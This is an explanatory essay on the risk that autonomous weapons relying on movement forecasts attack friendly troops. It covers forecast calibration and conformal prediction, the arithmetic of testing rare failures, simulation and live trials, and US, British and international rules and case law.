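As in Phase I, the simulator supplied accurate and complete friendly positions, so the games did not test errors in those positions, which matter most for fratricide. The Army later tried RAID in live exercises at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. There the software read friendly positions from the Army's command network, where some reports would have been late or missing. Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for those exercises.

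### Calibration

An army can use an inaccurate forecast safely if its stated uncertainty is correct. A forecast is calibrated if regions labelled 95 percent contain the true position 95 percent of the time. To check this, developers collect many past forecasts, find out where each unit was at the predicted time, and count how many were inside their regions. They should repeat the count for other labels, because a forecast can be right at one level and wrong at another. The column in the earlier example halted just after its report, which put it more than three standard deviations from its predicted position. If a tenth of columns do that, a region labelled 99 percent will contain no more than 90 percent of them, even if the region labelled 50 percent is about right.

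Overall coverage can look right even when coverage near friendly troops is poor. Suppose developers check 1,000 forecasts and find that the tracked unit's true position was inside the 95 percent region in 950 of them. The forecasts look perfectly calibrated. But in 50 of the 1,000 cases the unit was near friendly troops, and in only 30 of those was it inside the region. Coverage is therefore 60 percent where a mistake could kill friendly soldiers and almost 97 percent everywhere else.

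Such a pattern is plausible, since units in contact with the enemy are hard to forecast. Developers can find it only if they count those cases separately and have enough of them. With only five cases near friendly troops, two misses could be bad luck, because a well-calibrated 95 percent region would miss at least twice about 2 percent of the time. If developers check 20 groups of five cases, the chance that at least one group has two or more misses by luck alone is 37 percent.

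Forecasts that lead to attacks can also be wrong more often than forecasts overall. Planners cancel an attack when the forecast region for a friendly unit reaches the target. They go ahead when the region is clear of the target, even if it is clear only because the forecast is wrong. Suppose all 50 misses out of 1,000 forecasts are of this kind, and planners cancel 500 attacks because correct forecasts showed friendly troops too close. Of the 500 remaining attacks, 50 rely on a wrong forecast, so coverage among them is 90 percent, compared with 95 percent for all forecasts. Developers should therefore measure calibration for the attacks that planners would approve, as well as for all forecasts.

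### Conformal prediction

If a forecast is badly calibrated, developers can correct its regions with conformal prediction. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique needs no assumptions about the forecasting model and only minimal ones about the data. Developers can therefore use it with a Kalman filter or a neural network, without understanding why the model makes mistakes.

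Suppose they want circles with a 90 percent chance of containing a column ten minutes after its last report. They take 99 past forecasts that the model did not learn from and measure the distance between each forecast position and the true one. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 2.5 kilometres, they draw a circle with a radius of 2.5 kilometres around every new forecast. For n past cases and an accepted miss rate α, the rule is to take the error with rank

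p = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

as given in *Provably Guaranteed Polytopic Uncertainty Quantification for SLAM* (2026), a paper on robots that map their surroundings.

This works because, if the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The error therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the column is inside the circle.

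Under this rule, a high level of confidence requires many past cases. A 99.9 percent circle needs at least 999. With only 99, the rank is 100, but there are only 99 errors to choose from, so the method can't give a finite radius.

The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations as "all too common" and warns that the resulting prediction regions can be misleading. Ninety-nine forecasts for one column on one afternoon would be a poor basis for next week's attack, because they all share the same road, weather and orders.

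Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured what happens when the calibration cases differ from the test cases. They used almost 50,000 recorded tracks from civilian traffic and forecast each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, much as software carries a position report forward. When they drew the calibration and test cases from the same mix of driving, a circle of 24 metres contained the vehicle 90.1 percent of the time, close to the 90 percent target. When they calibrated on vehicles driving straight and tested on turning ones, coverage fell to 66.9 percent.

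Errors were almost the same in both cities, with 90 percent below 23.9 metres in Boston and below 23.7 metres in Singapore, because they depended on how vehicles moved rather than where they were. This suggests that unfamiliar movements may be more of a problem for an army than an unfamiliar country, although six seconds of civilian driving is weak evidence about ten minutes of movement in war.

The 90 percent figure is also only an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. Long and colleagues repeated the exercise 1,000 times, each time with 1,000 calibration cases, and only 55 percent of those sets produced circles that contained 90 percent of vehicles. Most of the others would have fallen short by only about one percentage point, and increasing the radius to between 26 and 27 metres removed the shortfall in almost every trial. With 99 calibration cases, the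 shortfall would often be larger, at around three points.

Conformal prediction also guarantees coverage only on average over all vehicles, so it doesn't rule out the 60 percent coverage near friendly troops. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) distinguishes this overall guarantee from a conditional one, which would hold in each situation. Long and colleagues note that an exact guarantee for every situation is generally unattainable without further assumptions, but that useful guarantees are possible for suitably restricted groups. Developers could, for example, calibrate separately on forecasts near friendly troops, if they had enough of those forecasts.

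They can also enlarge the circles in advance to allow for distribution shift. In the traffic experiment, circles of 30 to 37 metres brought coverage of turning vehicles back above 90 percent. But each of these corrections requires the user to specify beforehand how different the new conditions could be. The regions that *When Environments Shift* (2026) constructs around learned trajectory forecasts are likewise valid only while the shift stays within a chosen bound. Long and colleagues could check their allowance against recordings of turning vehicles, but an army has no such recordings of its next war, and an allowance based on exercises might be much too small.

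### Regions that adapt

Another approach is to adjust the regions as the results come in. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, describe the best-known method, adaptive conformal inference, which dates from 2021. After each forecast, the software checks whether the unit was inside the region and changes the radius:

new radius = old radius + η × (miss − α)

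Here miss is 1 if the unit was outside the predicted radius and 0 if it was inside, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 500 metres and a target miss rate of 10 percent, the radius grows by 450 metres after each miss and shrinks by 50 metres after each hit. The radius settles where there is one miss for every nine hits.

The guarantee is that, over a long enough run, the share of hits approaches 90 percent whatever the units do, even if an enemy chooses their movements to defeat the forecast. But it applies to the average, not to any one moment. As Liang and colleagues point out, a method can meet it with regions that always cover either everything or nothing. Circles that covered the whole map nine days out of ten and were empty on the tenth would have exactly 90 percent coverage, but a weapon that relied on them on the tenth day would have no protection.

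Real methods aren't that extreme, but their coverage does vary. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) notes that the chance of a miss at a given moment can be far from the target even when conditions are stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) finds that a very tight requirement on the long-run average can make momentary coverage swing back and forth. With a looser requirement, a method can keep the long-run guarantee and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction in stable conditions.

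The method also adapts only after it misses. Suppose the circles have a radius of 2.2 kilometres and columns suddenly start halting just after they report, which puts them 3.3 kilometres from the forecast. The method has to miss three times in a row before the radius grows large enough to include them. Three misses do little harm in weather forecasting or sales, but if planners use the circles to keep weapons away from friendly columns, each miss exposes a column to possible attack.

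Liang and colleagues propose a faster response: the software watches for an unusual number of misses and starts over when it finds one. With a 90 percent target, 100 forecasts should produce about 10 misses, so 25 would be a clear sign of change. The software checks periods with different starting points because a week with too many misses can cancel out a week with too few. Their theory assumes that cases are independent, but vehicles in a column tend to halt together.

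All this requires finding out where the unit actually was. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods typically assume the true outcome becomes known after every forecast. Several papers relax this assumption. The method in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) compensates for gaps by making larger adjustments, so if the true outcome arrives only a quarter of the time, each adjustment is four times as large. That works if the gaps are unrelated to the errors, but in combat they are related. Suppose the circles contain 95 percent of the platoons that report again but only 60 percent of those that stay silent. The software receives results only from the first group, so it records fewer misses than its target rate and makes the circles smaller for all platoons.

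The method in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requests the truth in some rounds, as an officer might radio a platoon to ask where it is. It also works with late answers if the delay has a limit. If the software makes a forecast every minute and answers can take up to 30 minutes, it runs 30 copies of the method in turn, and each copy learns from every thirtieth forecast. This does not cover a platoon that never answers. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) addresses false answers. For example, a ghost icon inside the circle would count as a hit and shrink the next circle.

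Using forecasts can make them less reliable because other people react, as in the example of the convoy that could choose between two roads. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) addresses this problem for robots that move among other agents. Its method recalibrates the regions on movements recorded while the robot is using them, and repeats this until the regions stop changing. The argument that they will stop depends on reactions changing gradually, but an enemy may change all his routes overnight.

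### The shortage of ground truth

Kott and Milks wanted to test RAID on real battles, but they found very few in which anyone had recorded the enemy's actual positions with enough accuracy and certainty. Live exercises were often realistic, but they were expensive and the researchers could rarely control what happened in them, so they used simulation instead.

A simulator can record far more than any battlefield sensor. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) describes another DARPA programme, which ran simulated battles between 2004 and 2007. For every moment, the researchers recorded the true situation, such as how many enemy soldiers were in a certain forest, along with what the sensors had observed and what the friendly soldiers had recognised. With these records, developers can separate errors in the reports from errors in interpreting them, which largely answers Kott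 and Milks's objection to the absolute definition. But players and programmers decide where the simulated soldiers go, so even a perfect record of their movements is weak evidence of how real soldiers, who are afraid of being killed, will move.

The war in Ukraine has produced far more data than earlier wars. By January 2026, Ukraine had systematically logged combat statistics and collected millions of hours of drone footage, according to *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies* (The Independent). That month, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) described a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian defence companies can train and validate their algorithms. In March, the defence minister offered allies access to data including millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield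 data access to allies’ AI models*). An agreement signed in August made Britain the first foreign country with access to the Avengers AI Labs platform. Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models there, but the data will stay inside Ukraine's protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes pictures of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones that developers use to train models to recognise and classify objects. These pictures should help a great deal with recognising targets, but a labelled picture of a tank shows only what it is and where it was at that moment. To check a ten-minute movement forecast, developers must also know where the same tank was ten minutes later. Five million frames would last about 56 hours at 25 frames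 a second, and frames chosen for labelling need not be consecutive.

The unedited footage could be more useful, since a drone that follows a vehicle for ten minutes records its track. But the footage covers only vehicles that somebody found and chose to follow, and the track ends if a weapon destroys the vehicle. Ukraine's defence ministry claims that systems trained on the data help to identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. The true share is probably lower, because that figure also cannot count vehicles that neither people nor software noticed.

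*Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) uses conformal prediction to put intervals around forecasts of how many people will die, but the method has not yet been applied to forecasts of troop movements. Deaths are hard to count, but researchers can revise the count for years afterwards, whereas they cannot go back to find out which side of a hill a platoon was on at a given minute.

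Ground truth for friendly units is much easier to get, because an army can record the positions of its own vehicles. In an exercise, developers could withhold a platoon's reports from the model for 30 minutes while a recorder in each vehicle kept logging, then compare the forecast with the log. If 5 percent of the forecasts concern units close to both other friendly troops and the enemy, collecting the 999 such cases needed for a 99.9 percent region would take about 20,000 forecasts. This figure does not include trials of the whole weapon.

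Such a trial is feasible for an army that exercises all year, and it would test the forecasts that matter most for fratricide. But the developers choose which platoons go silent in the trial, whereas in combat the enemy strongly influences which ones do.

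## Testing and approving the whole weapon

A weapon can attack friendly troops even when its forecast is well calibrated, because the outcome also depends on its sensors and radio links, the classifier that labels vehicles, the rules for attacking and the people who launch it. An army that wants to know how often the weapon will hit its own troops has to test all of these together with the forecast.

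In an illustrative case, planners declare an area clear of friendly forces, but in 5 percent of attacks a friendly vehicle is there. The weapon detects that vehicle 90 percent of the time, the classifier labels it hostile 10 percent of the time, and half the time nobody aborts the attack. Multiplying the four figures gives one attack on a friendly vehicle in about 440 engagements. If a better forecast cuts the 5 percent to 1 percent, the risk falls to about one in 2,200. But if mud on the vehicles then makes the classifier label them hostile 50 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the risk returns to about one in 440.

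The steps can also fail together. If a broken radio kept planners from knowing the vehicle was there, aborts might fail 95 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The risk would then almost double, and separate tests of the forecast, the classifier and the abort link would not show the increase.

Some faults appear only when engineers connect the parts. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student report from the U.S. Naval Postgraduate School, gives an example from air defence in which two automated aids give conflicting results, the software selects the wrong action, and an enemy missile gets through. A forecast and a classifier can also give conflicting results about whether a vehicle is friendly.

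Commanders may also take more risks when they have a better forecast. If the forecast cuts the chance of an accident in each attack to a fifth, but commanders trust it enough to launch five times as many attacks near friendly troops, the number of accidents stays the same.

### Thirty thousand trials without a failure

Attacks on friendly forces should be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. If a weapon attacks its own side in a fraction p of engagements, the chance that n independent trials all pass without such an attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

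(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean trials the bound is 3 percent, so testers still can't rule out a weapon that hits its own side once in 40 engagements. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or more than eight years at ten a day. If one trial ends in an attack on friendly forces, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

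Even a weapon that meets the requirement will often fail this test. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. The requirement of 1 in 10,000 also may not be strict enough. An army that launches 10,000 attacks with weapons that fail at that rate has a 63 percent chance of hitting its own side at least once.

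The trials must be independent. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each, and every repeat of a scenario gives the same result, they learn about as much as they would from 300 trials. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1 percent.

The trials must also resemble the engagements the army expects to fight. Suppose friendly troops are near the target in 5 percent of the 30,000 trials, or 1,500 of them. Only those trials can end in an attack on friendly forces, so the bound for engagements near friendly troops is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. If the army then uses the weapon near its own troops half the time, the bound for all engagements is 1 in 1,000, ten times the 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to show.

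### Testing the dangerous cases on purpose

By the same arithmetic, testers can run fewer trials if they test only near friendly troops, because engagements with no friendly troops nearby add nothing to the risk of hitting them. If friendly troops are close to the target in 1 percent of engagements, the weapon can meet the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 by hitting them in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases. Testers can show this with 300 trials near friendly troops in which the weapon hits none of them.

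This is the most useful method available, but the saving depends on the 1 percent figure being right. If the fighting is closer than expected and the true share is 10 percent, the same 300 trials support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. Testers can also stage only the dangerous cases they think of, such as a platoon that is ahead of schedule or a truck with a dead transponder. Random trials have a small chance of finding a failure that nobody has imagined, so it would be a mistake to spend the whole budget on staged cases.

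### Simulation

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements without endangering anyone. Programmers can also make rare events common in the simulation and correct the results afterwards. Suppose columns halt unexpectedly in 1 percent of real engagements, and the weapon attacks friendly forces in 0.8 percent of those and in no others. An ordinary run of 10,000 simulated engagements would include about 100 halts and probably one attack on friendly forces or none. If the programmers make columns halt in half the engagements, the same run will produce about 40 attacks in 5,000 halts, a rate of 0.8 percent. Multiplying that by the real 1 percent gives an overall rate of 1 attack in 12,500 engagements.

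Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations". One reason for caution with weapons that rely on movement forecasts is that simulated units may move exactly as predicted.

The designer in the earlier example assumed that a column has a 5 percent chance of halting in any minute, or 40 percent over ten minutes. If the simulator's programmers use the same figure, 40 percent of the simulated columns will halt within ten minutes, and the forecast will look well calibrated. But if real columns under fire have a 15 percent chance of halting in any minute, 80 percent of them will halt within ten minutes. Running the simulation more times would not reveal the error, because it would only measure the 40 percent more precisely.

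This can happen even if the programmers didn't copy the figure. Both teams may have taken it from the same exercise, or the developers may have trained the forecast on the simulator's output. Testers can reduce the problem by having a separate team write the movement model, by letting people control the units, as in the RAID wargames, or by replaying recorded tracks, although recorded vehicles can't react to the weapon. Testers should also vary the halting rate widely and report the worst result as well as the average.

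### Real equipment with simulated data

A simulator usually contains a simplified copy of the weapon's software and radio network. Testers can replace the copy with the real equipment and simulate only what it receives. *The Navy Distributed Engineering Plant (DEP) Bottom Up Review* (Foster, Flory and colleagues, 2009) describes the Distributed Engineering Plant, a large test bed of this kind that the U.S. Navy built for air defence.

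The plant connects laboratories across the United States over a secure network. Each laboratory runs a real combat system, such as Aegis, and an operations centre in Virginia sends all of them the same scripted air battle at the same time. The radar data and the ships' data networks, Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, are simulated. Four or five combat systems typically take part. Engineers record what each system does and look for differences between the systems' pictures of the air battle.

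Tests like these can show that one system drops an identity that another has sent, which nobody could find by testing either system alone. Such a test bed is designed to expose faults like the one on the USS Gettysburg, where software sometimes failed to match identification replies to shared tracks. The test bed can also run unfinished software, while developers still have time to fix it.

But the scripted aircraft do only what the scriptwriters thought of. Operators hardly touch the equipment during a test, which isolates the machines' behaviour but doesn't show whether a tired crew would notice a missing reply. Foster and colleagues also found that the committee certifying combat systems gave the testers its objectives but not the full requirements behind them, so some of the analysis did not answer the committee's questions.

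The committee was also supposed to make sure crews learned of known faults and how to work around them. This matters as much as finding the faults, because a crew, like the Gettysburg's, can't allow for a fault it doesn't know about.

### Live trials

Live trials can reveal problems that nobody put into a simulator, such as mud on a lens, hills that block a radio or a soldier who packs the equipment away early. Road marches with real vehicles exposed the lagging and ghost icons in the Army's Blue Force Tracking.

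An army can test the weapon by flying it without a warhead over an exercise and recording which vehicles it would have attacked, since no army will fire live warheads near its own troops. The organisers know where every vehicle is, so they can count the mistakes. The result is less informative if both sides in the exercise drive the same army's vehicles. Telling the sides apart is then unusually hard for the classifier, or artificially easy if the organisers mark the enemy's vehicles with bright panels.

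An army might manage 300 such flights, which could at best support a bound of 1 percent. The flights are more useful for checking the simulator, because they produce plenty of common errors even if the weapon never attacks friendly forces. If the classifier mislabels 10 percent of friendly vehicles in the simulator but 20 out of 100 in the field, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 500 such tests. The simulator is then wrong about the classifier, and its estimate of how often the weapon attacks friendly forces is probably wrong too.

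### Software updates

The results of the 30,000 trials apply only to the version of the software that testers used. If developers retrain the classifier on new pictures of enemy tanks, it may become better at recognising those tanks and worse at recognising friendly ones. Retraining can change a neural network's outputs on inputs unrelated to the new data, so developers can't assume that a small update will have a small effect.

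If an army updates its weapons every month, repeating the full test each time would take about 1,000 trials a day. Developers can instead replay stored camera images and position reports through the new version and check whether its decisions differ from the old version's. This takes few resources and catches many faults. But if the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the stored images don't show what its camera would have seen after the turn.

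The weapon can also become less safe without an update. The network's engineers may change the format of a time stamp, or an ally may arrive with a different type of vehicle. Friendly crews may weld cages onto their tanks to stop drones, which gives the tanks an outline that was absent from the classifier's training data.

### Monitoring weapons in use

Armies can keep testing a weapon after they field it by recording what it received, what it decided and what happened. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the U.S. Navy's research office, includes such logs among 13 categories of risk to consider before handing decisions to a machine. It divides the categories into 565 questions that officials could turn into contract requirements or commanders could use as a checklist before a mission. One category covers whether a mission's length and area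 invalidate the assumptions that planners made beforehand, a problem much like that of the friendly column that drives into a search area.

Staffs should count near misses as well as accidental attacks on friendly forces, because near misses are much more common and an increase shows up sooner. Whenever a friendly unit reports again after a silence, software can compare its position with the forecast, whether or not anyone attacked. Staffs can also count how often a friendly unit turned up in an area that planners had declared clear.

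The 3/n rule also applies in war, but only if failures would be noticed. After 1,000 attacks with no known fratricide, the upper bound on the fratricide rate is 0.3 percent if investigators recognise every case, and 0.6 percent if they recognise only half. They may miss cases because a drone without a radio link destroys its own log when it explodes, and a friendly vehicle found burned out near enemy lines may appear to have been destroyed by the enemy.

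An automatic monitor on the weapon can abort an attack when the inputs look unusual. It would probably miss a stale position with a fresh time stamp, because that input looks normal. If every weapon on the network has the same fault, many may attack before anyone has analysed the first log.

### The Pentagon's directive

The main U.S. rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its stated aim is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition covers friendly forces as well as civilians. It includes the attack on the hypothetical platoon, even though the weapon worked as designed, because the planners did not intend to attack the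 platoon.

The directive requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. After the initial operational tests, developers must check every later change for damage to critical safety features, using automated tests where feasible. This is a sensible way to handle updates. But the directive's requirement to "minimise" sets no numerical threshold. Developers could claim to have met it after 300 trials or after 30,000, so officials have to judge whether the evidence is enough.

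Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the directive exempts it. The exemptions include weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption would cover much of what Patriot and Aegis do, so the kind of system with the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft would not need senior review. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements. For other weapons, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

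Stumborg and colleagues report that by December 2021, nine years after the process began, the armed services had put forward no weapon that needed the review. The 2023 text was evidently still in force in May 2026, when the Pentagon's research chief agreed at a Senate hearing that it needed updating.

### Operational testing and the test office

U.S. law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions by typical military users. For a major programme, the services must complete it before full-rate production, and an assessment based only on computer models or simulation does not count. These rules make operational testing the closest legal equivalent to a test of the whole weapon. They may not cover cheap drones, because even a programme that buys tens of thousands of them may not reach the spending level that makes it "major".

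In December 2024, the Pentagon issued a manual for this kind of testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Manual 5000.101). A companion manual covers the validation of simulations used as test evidence. Both fall under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office (DOT&E) oversees the armed services' tests and reports on them to Congress. DOT&E also published the findings on Blue Force Tracking's frozen and ghost icons.

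Five months later, in May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The official reason, given in his memorandum, was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

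Operational testing continues despite the cuts because the services still run their own tests, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated theirs. But the services also want the weapons they are testing. With half the staff, the office has fewer people to ask whether the 300 trials were independent or where the simulator's halting rate came from, while the Pentagon is buying more systems that need this scrutiny.

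### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to all the ministry's uses of AI, from office software to weapons, and turns five principles from a 2022 policy into instructions. Major parts of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams must assess a system's ethical risks, produce evidence that it is reliable and keep managing it after it enters service.

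One of the five principles requires teams to consider a system's effects on people, who include British soldiers. JSP 936, like the American directive, leaves the acceptable failure rate to the officials in charge of each project. This is defensible for rules that cover both translation tools and missiles, but it makes a missile's approval depend heavily on the rate its own project chose.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

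International rules might have set a stricter standard. From 16 to 20 November 2026, countries met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts had drafted elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons over three years. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so it too treated the system as a whole. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

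The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a recent UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

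The outcome therefore places no new limit on weapons that might attack friendly forces. A later agreement could help indirectly, because a weapon that reliably identifies its targets is safer for everyone nearby, whichever side they are on. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft of the experts' report required testing in "realistic and variable" environments and adequate reliability in how weapons identify and select targets. The experts revised that draft on 3 September, the day before they adopted it, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

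The ICRC proposed two additions out of concern for civilians and others whom the law protects, and they would affect friendly troops very differently. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would also protect friendly infantry from them, but limiting the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, would not protect a friendly tank crew, because their tank is also military by nature.

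### What the law of armed conflict covers

The law of armed conflict gives troops little protection from their own state's weapons. Its central rule, distinction, requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants but does not require them to tell friendly combatants from enemy ones. The proportionality rule limits expected harm to civilians and does not count harm to soldiers on either side. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, so it is doubtful that an accidental strike on one's own platoon legally counts as an attack.

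The exceptions concern deliberate abuse. In 2017, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court ruled in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander, that members of an armed group can be victims of the war crimes of rape and sexual slavery when their own side commits them. The ruling does not cover a soldier whose own army hits him by mistake.

Even a mistaken attack on civilians is not automatically unlawful. As Charles Trumbull explains in his Lieber Institute article, its legality depends on whether the attacker made a reasonable, good-faith judgement from the information he had or should have had. Planners who rely on a tested forecast may well meet that standard, but they may not if they know the forecast is useless near the front. Trumbull notes that people hold these duties and cannot pass them to a machine. But when the victims are the planners' own soldiers, blame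 is usually decided under military discipline and national law.

### Smith v Ministry of Defence

Britain's Supreme Court considered a friendly-fire death in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). On 25 March 2003, near Basra in southern Iraq, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another. The commander of the tank that fired had seen hot spots through a thermal sight and mistaken them for enemy soldiers. The attack killed Corporal Stephen Allbutt and another soldier and injured two more.

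Allbutt's widow and the injured men claimed that the ministry had been negligent long before the decision to fire, and did not sue over that decision itself. They said the ministry should have fitted the tanks with equipment to identify friendly vehicles and to show crews where they were and which way they were looking, and should have trained the crews properly to recognise friendly vehicles. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the case without a trial, relying on combat immunity, a doctrine that prevents negligence claims over actions in battle.

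The Supreme Court let the claims continue by four votes to three. The majority read combat immunity narrowly, as covering people who make decisions under the pressure of active operations, but officials who choose a tank's equipment or plan its crew's training usually have time to think. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent, and the majority warned judges not to impose unrealistic duties on the armed forces. Lord Mance, who dissented, feared that the ruling would lead to the "judicialisation of war", since a lawyer can trace almost any death in battle to an earlier choice about equipment or training.

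The majority's reasoning could matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, although the case did not involve one. Months or years before the battle, designers and officials make many of the decisions that determine whether such a weapon attacks friendly forces. They decide whether it carries an IFF interrogator, how old a position report it may use and how many trials are enough. These decisions resemble fitting equipment to a tank more than firing its gun. An officer who launches the weapon under fire would probably still have combat immunity.

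A bereaved family would still have to prove what went wrong, and might need the weapon's logs to do it. Since 2021, British law has generally barred injury and death claims from overseas operations after six years, though families who learn late that they may have a claim can get more time. Such a claim would be much harder in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members and their families cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from military service. Its decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) often protects manufacturers too, if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers it knew about. The last condition gives a manufacturer a reason to report a forecast's known errors to the army that buys it.
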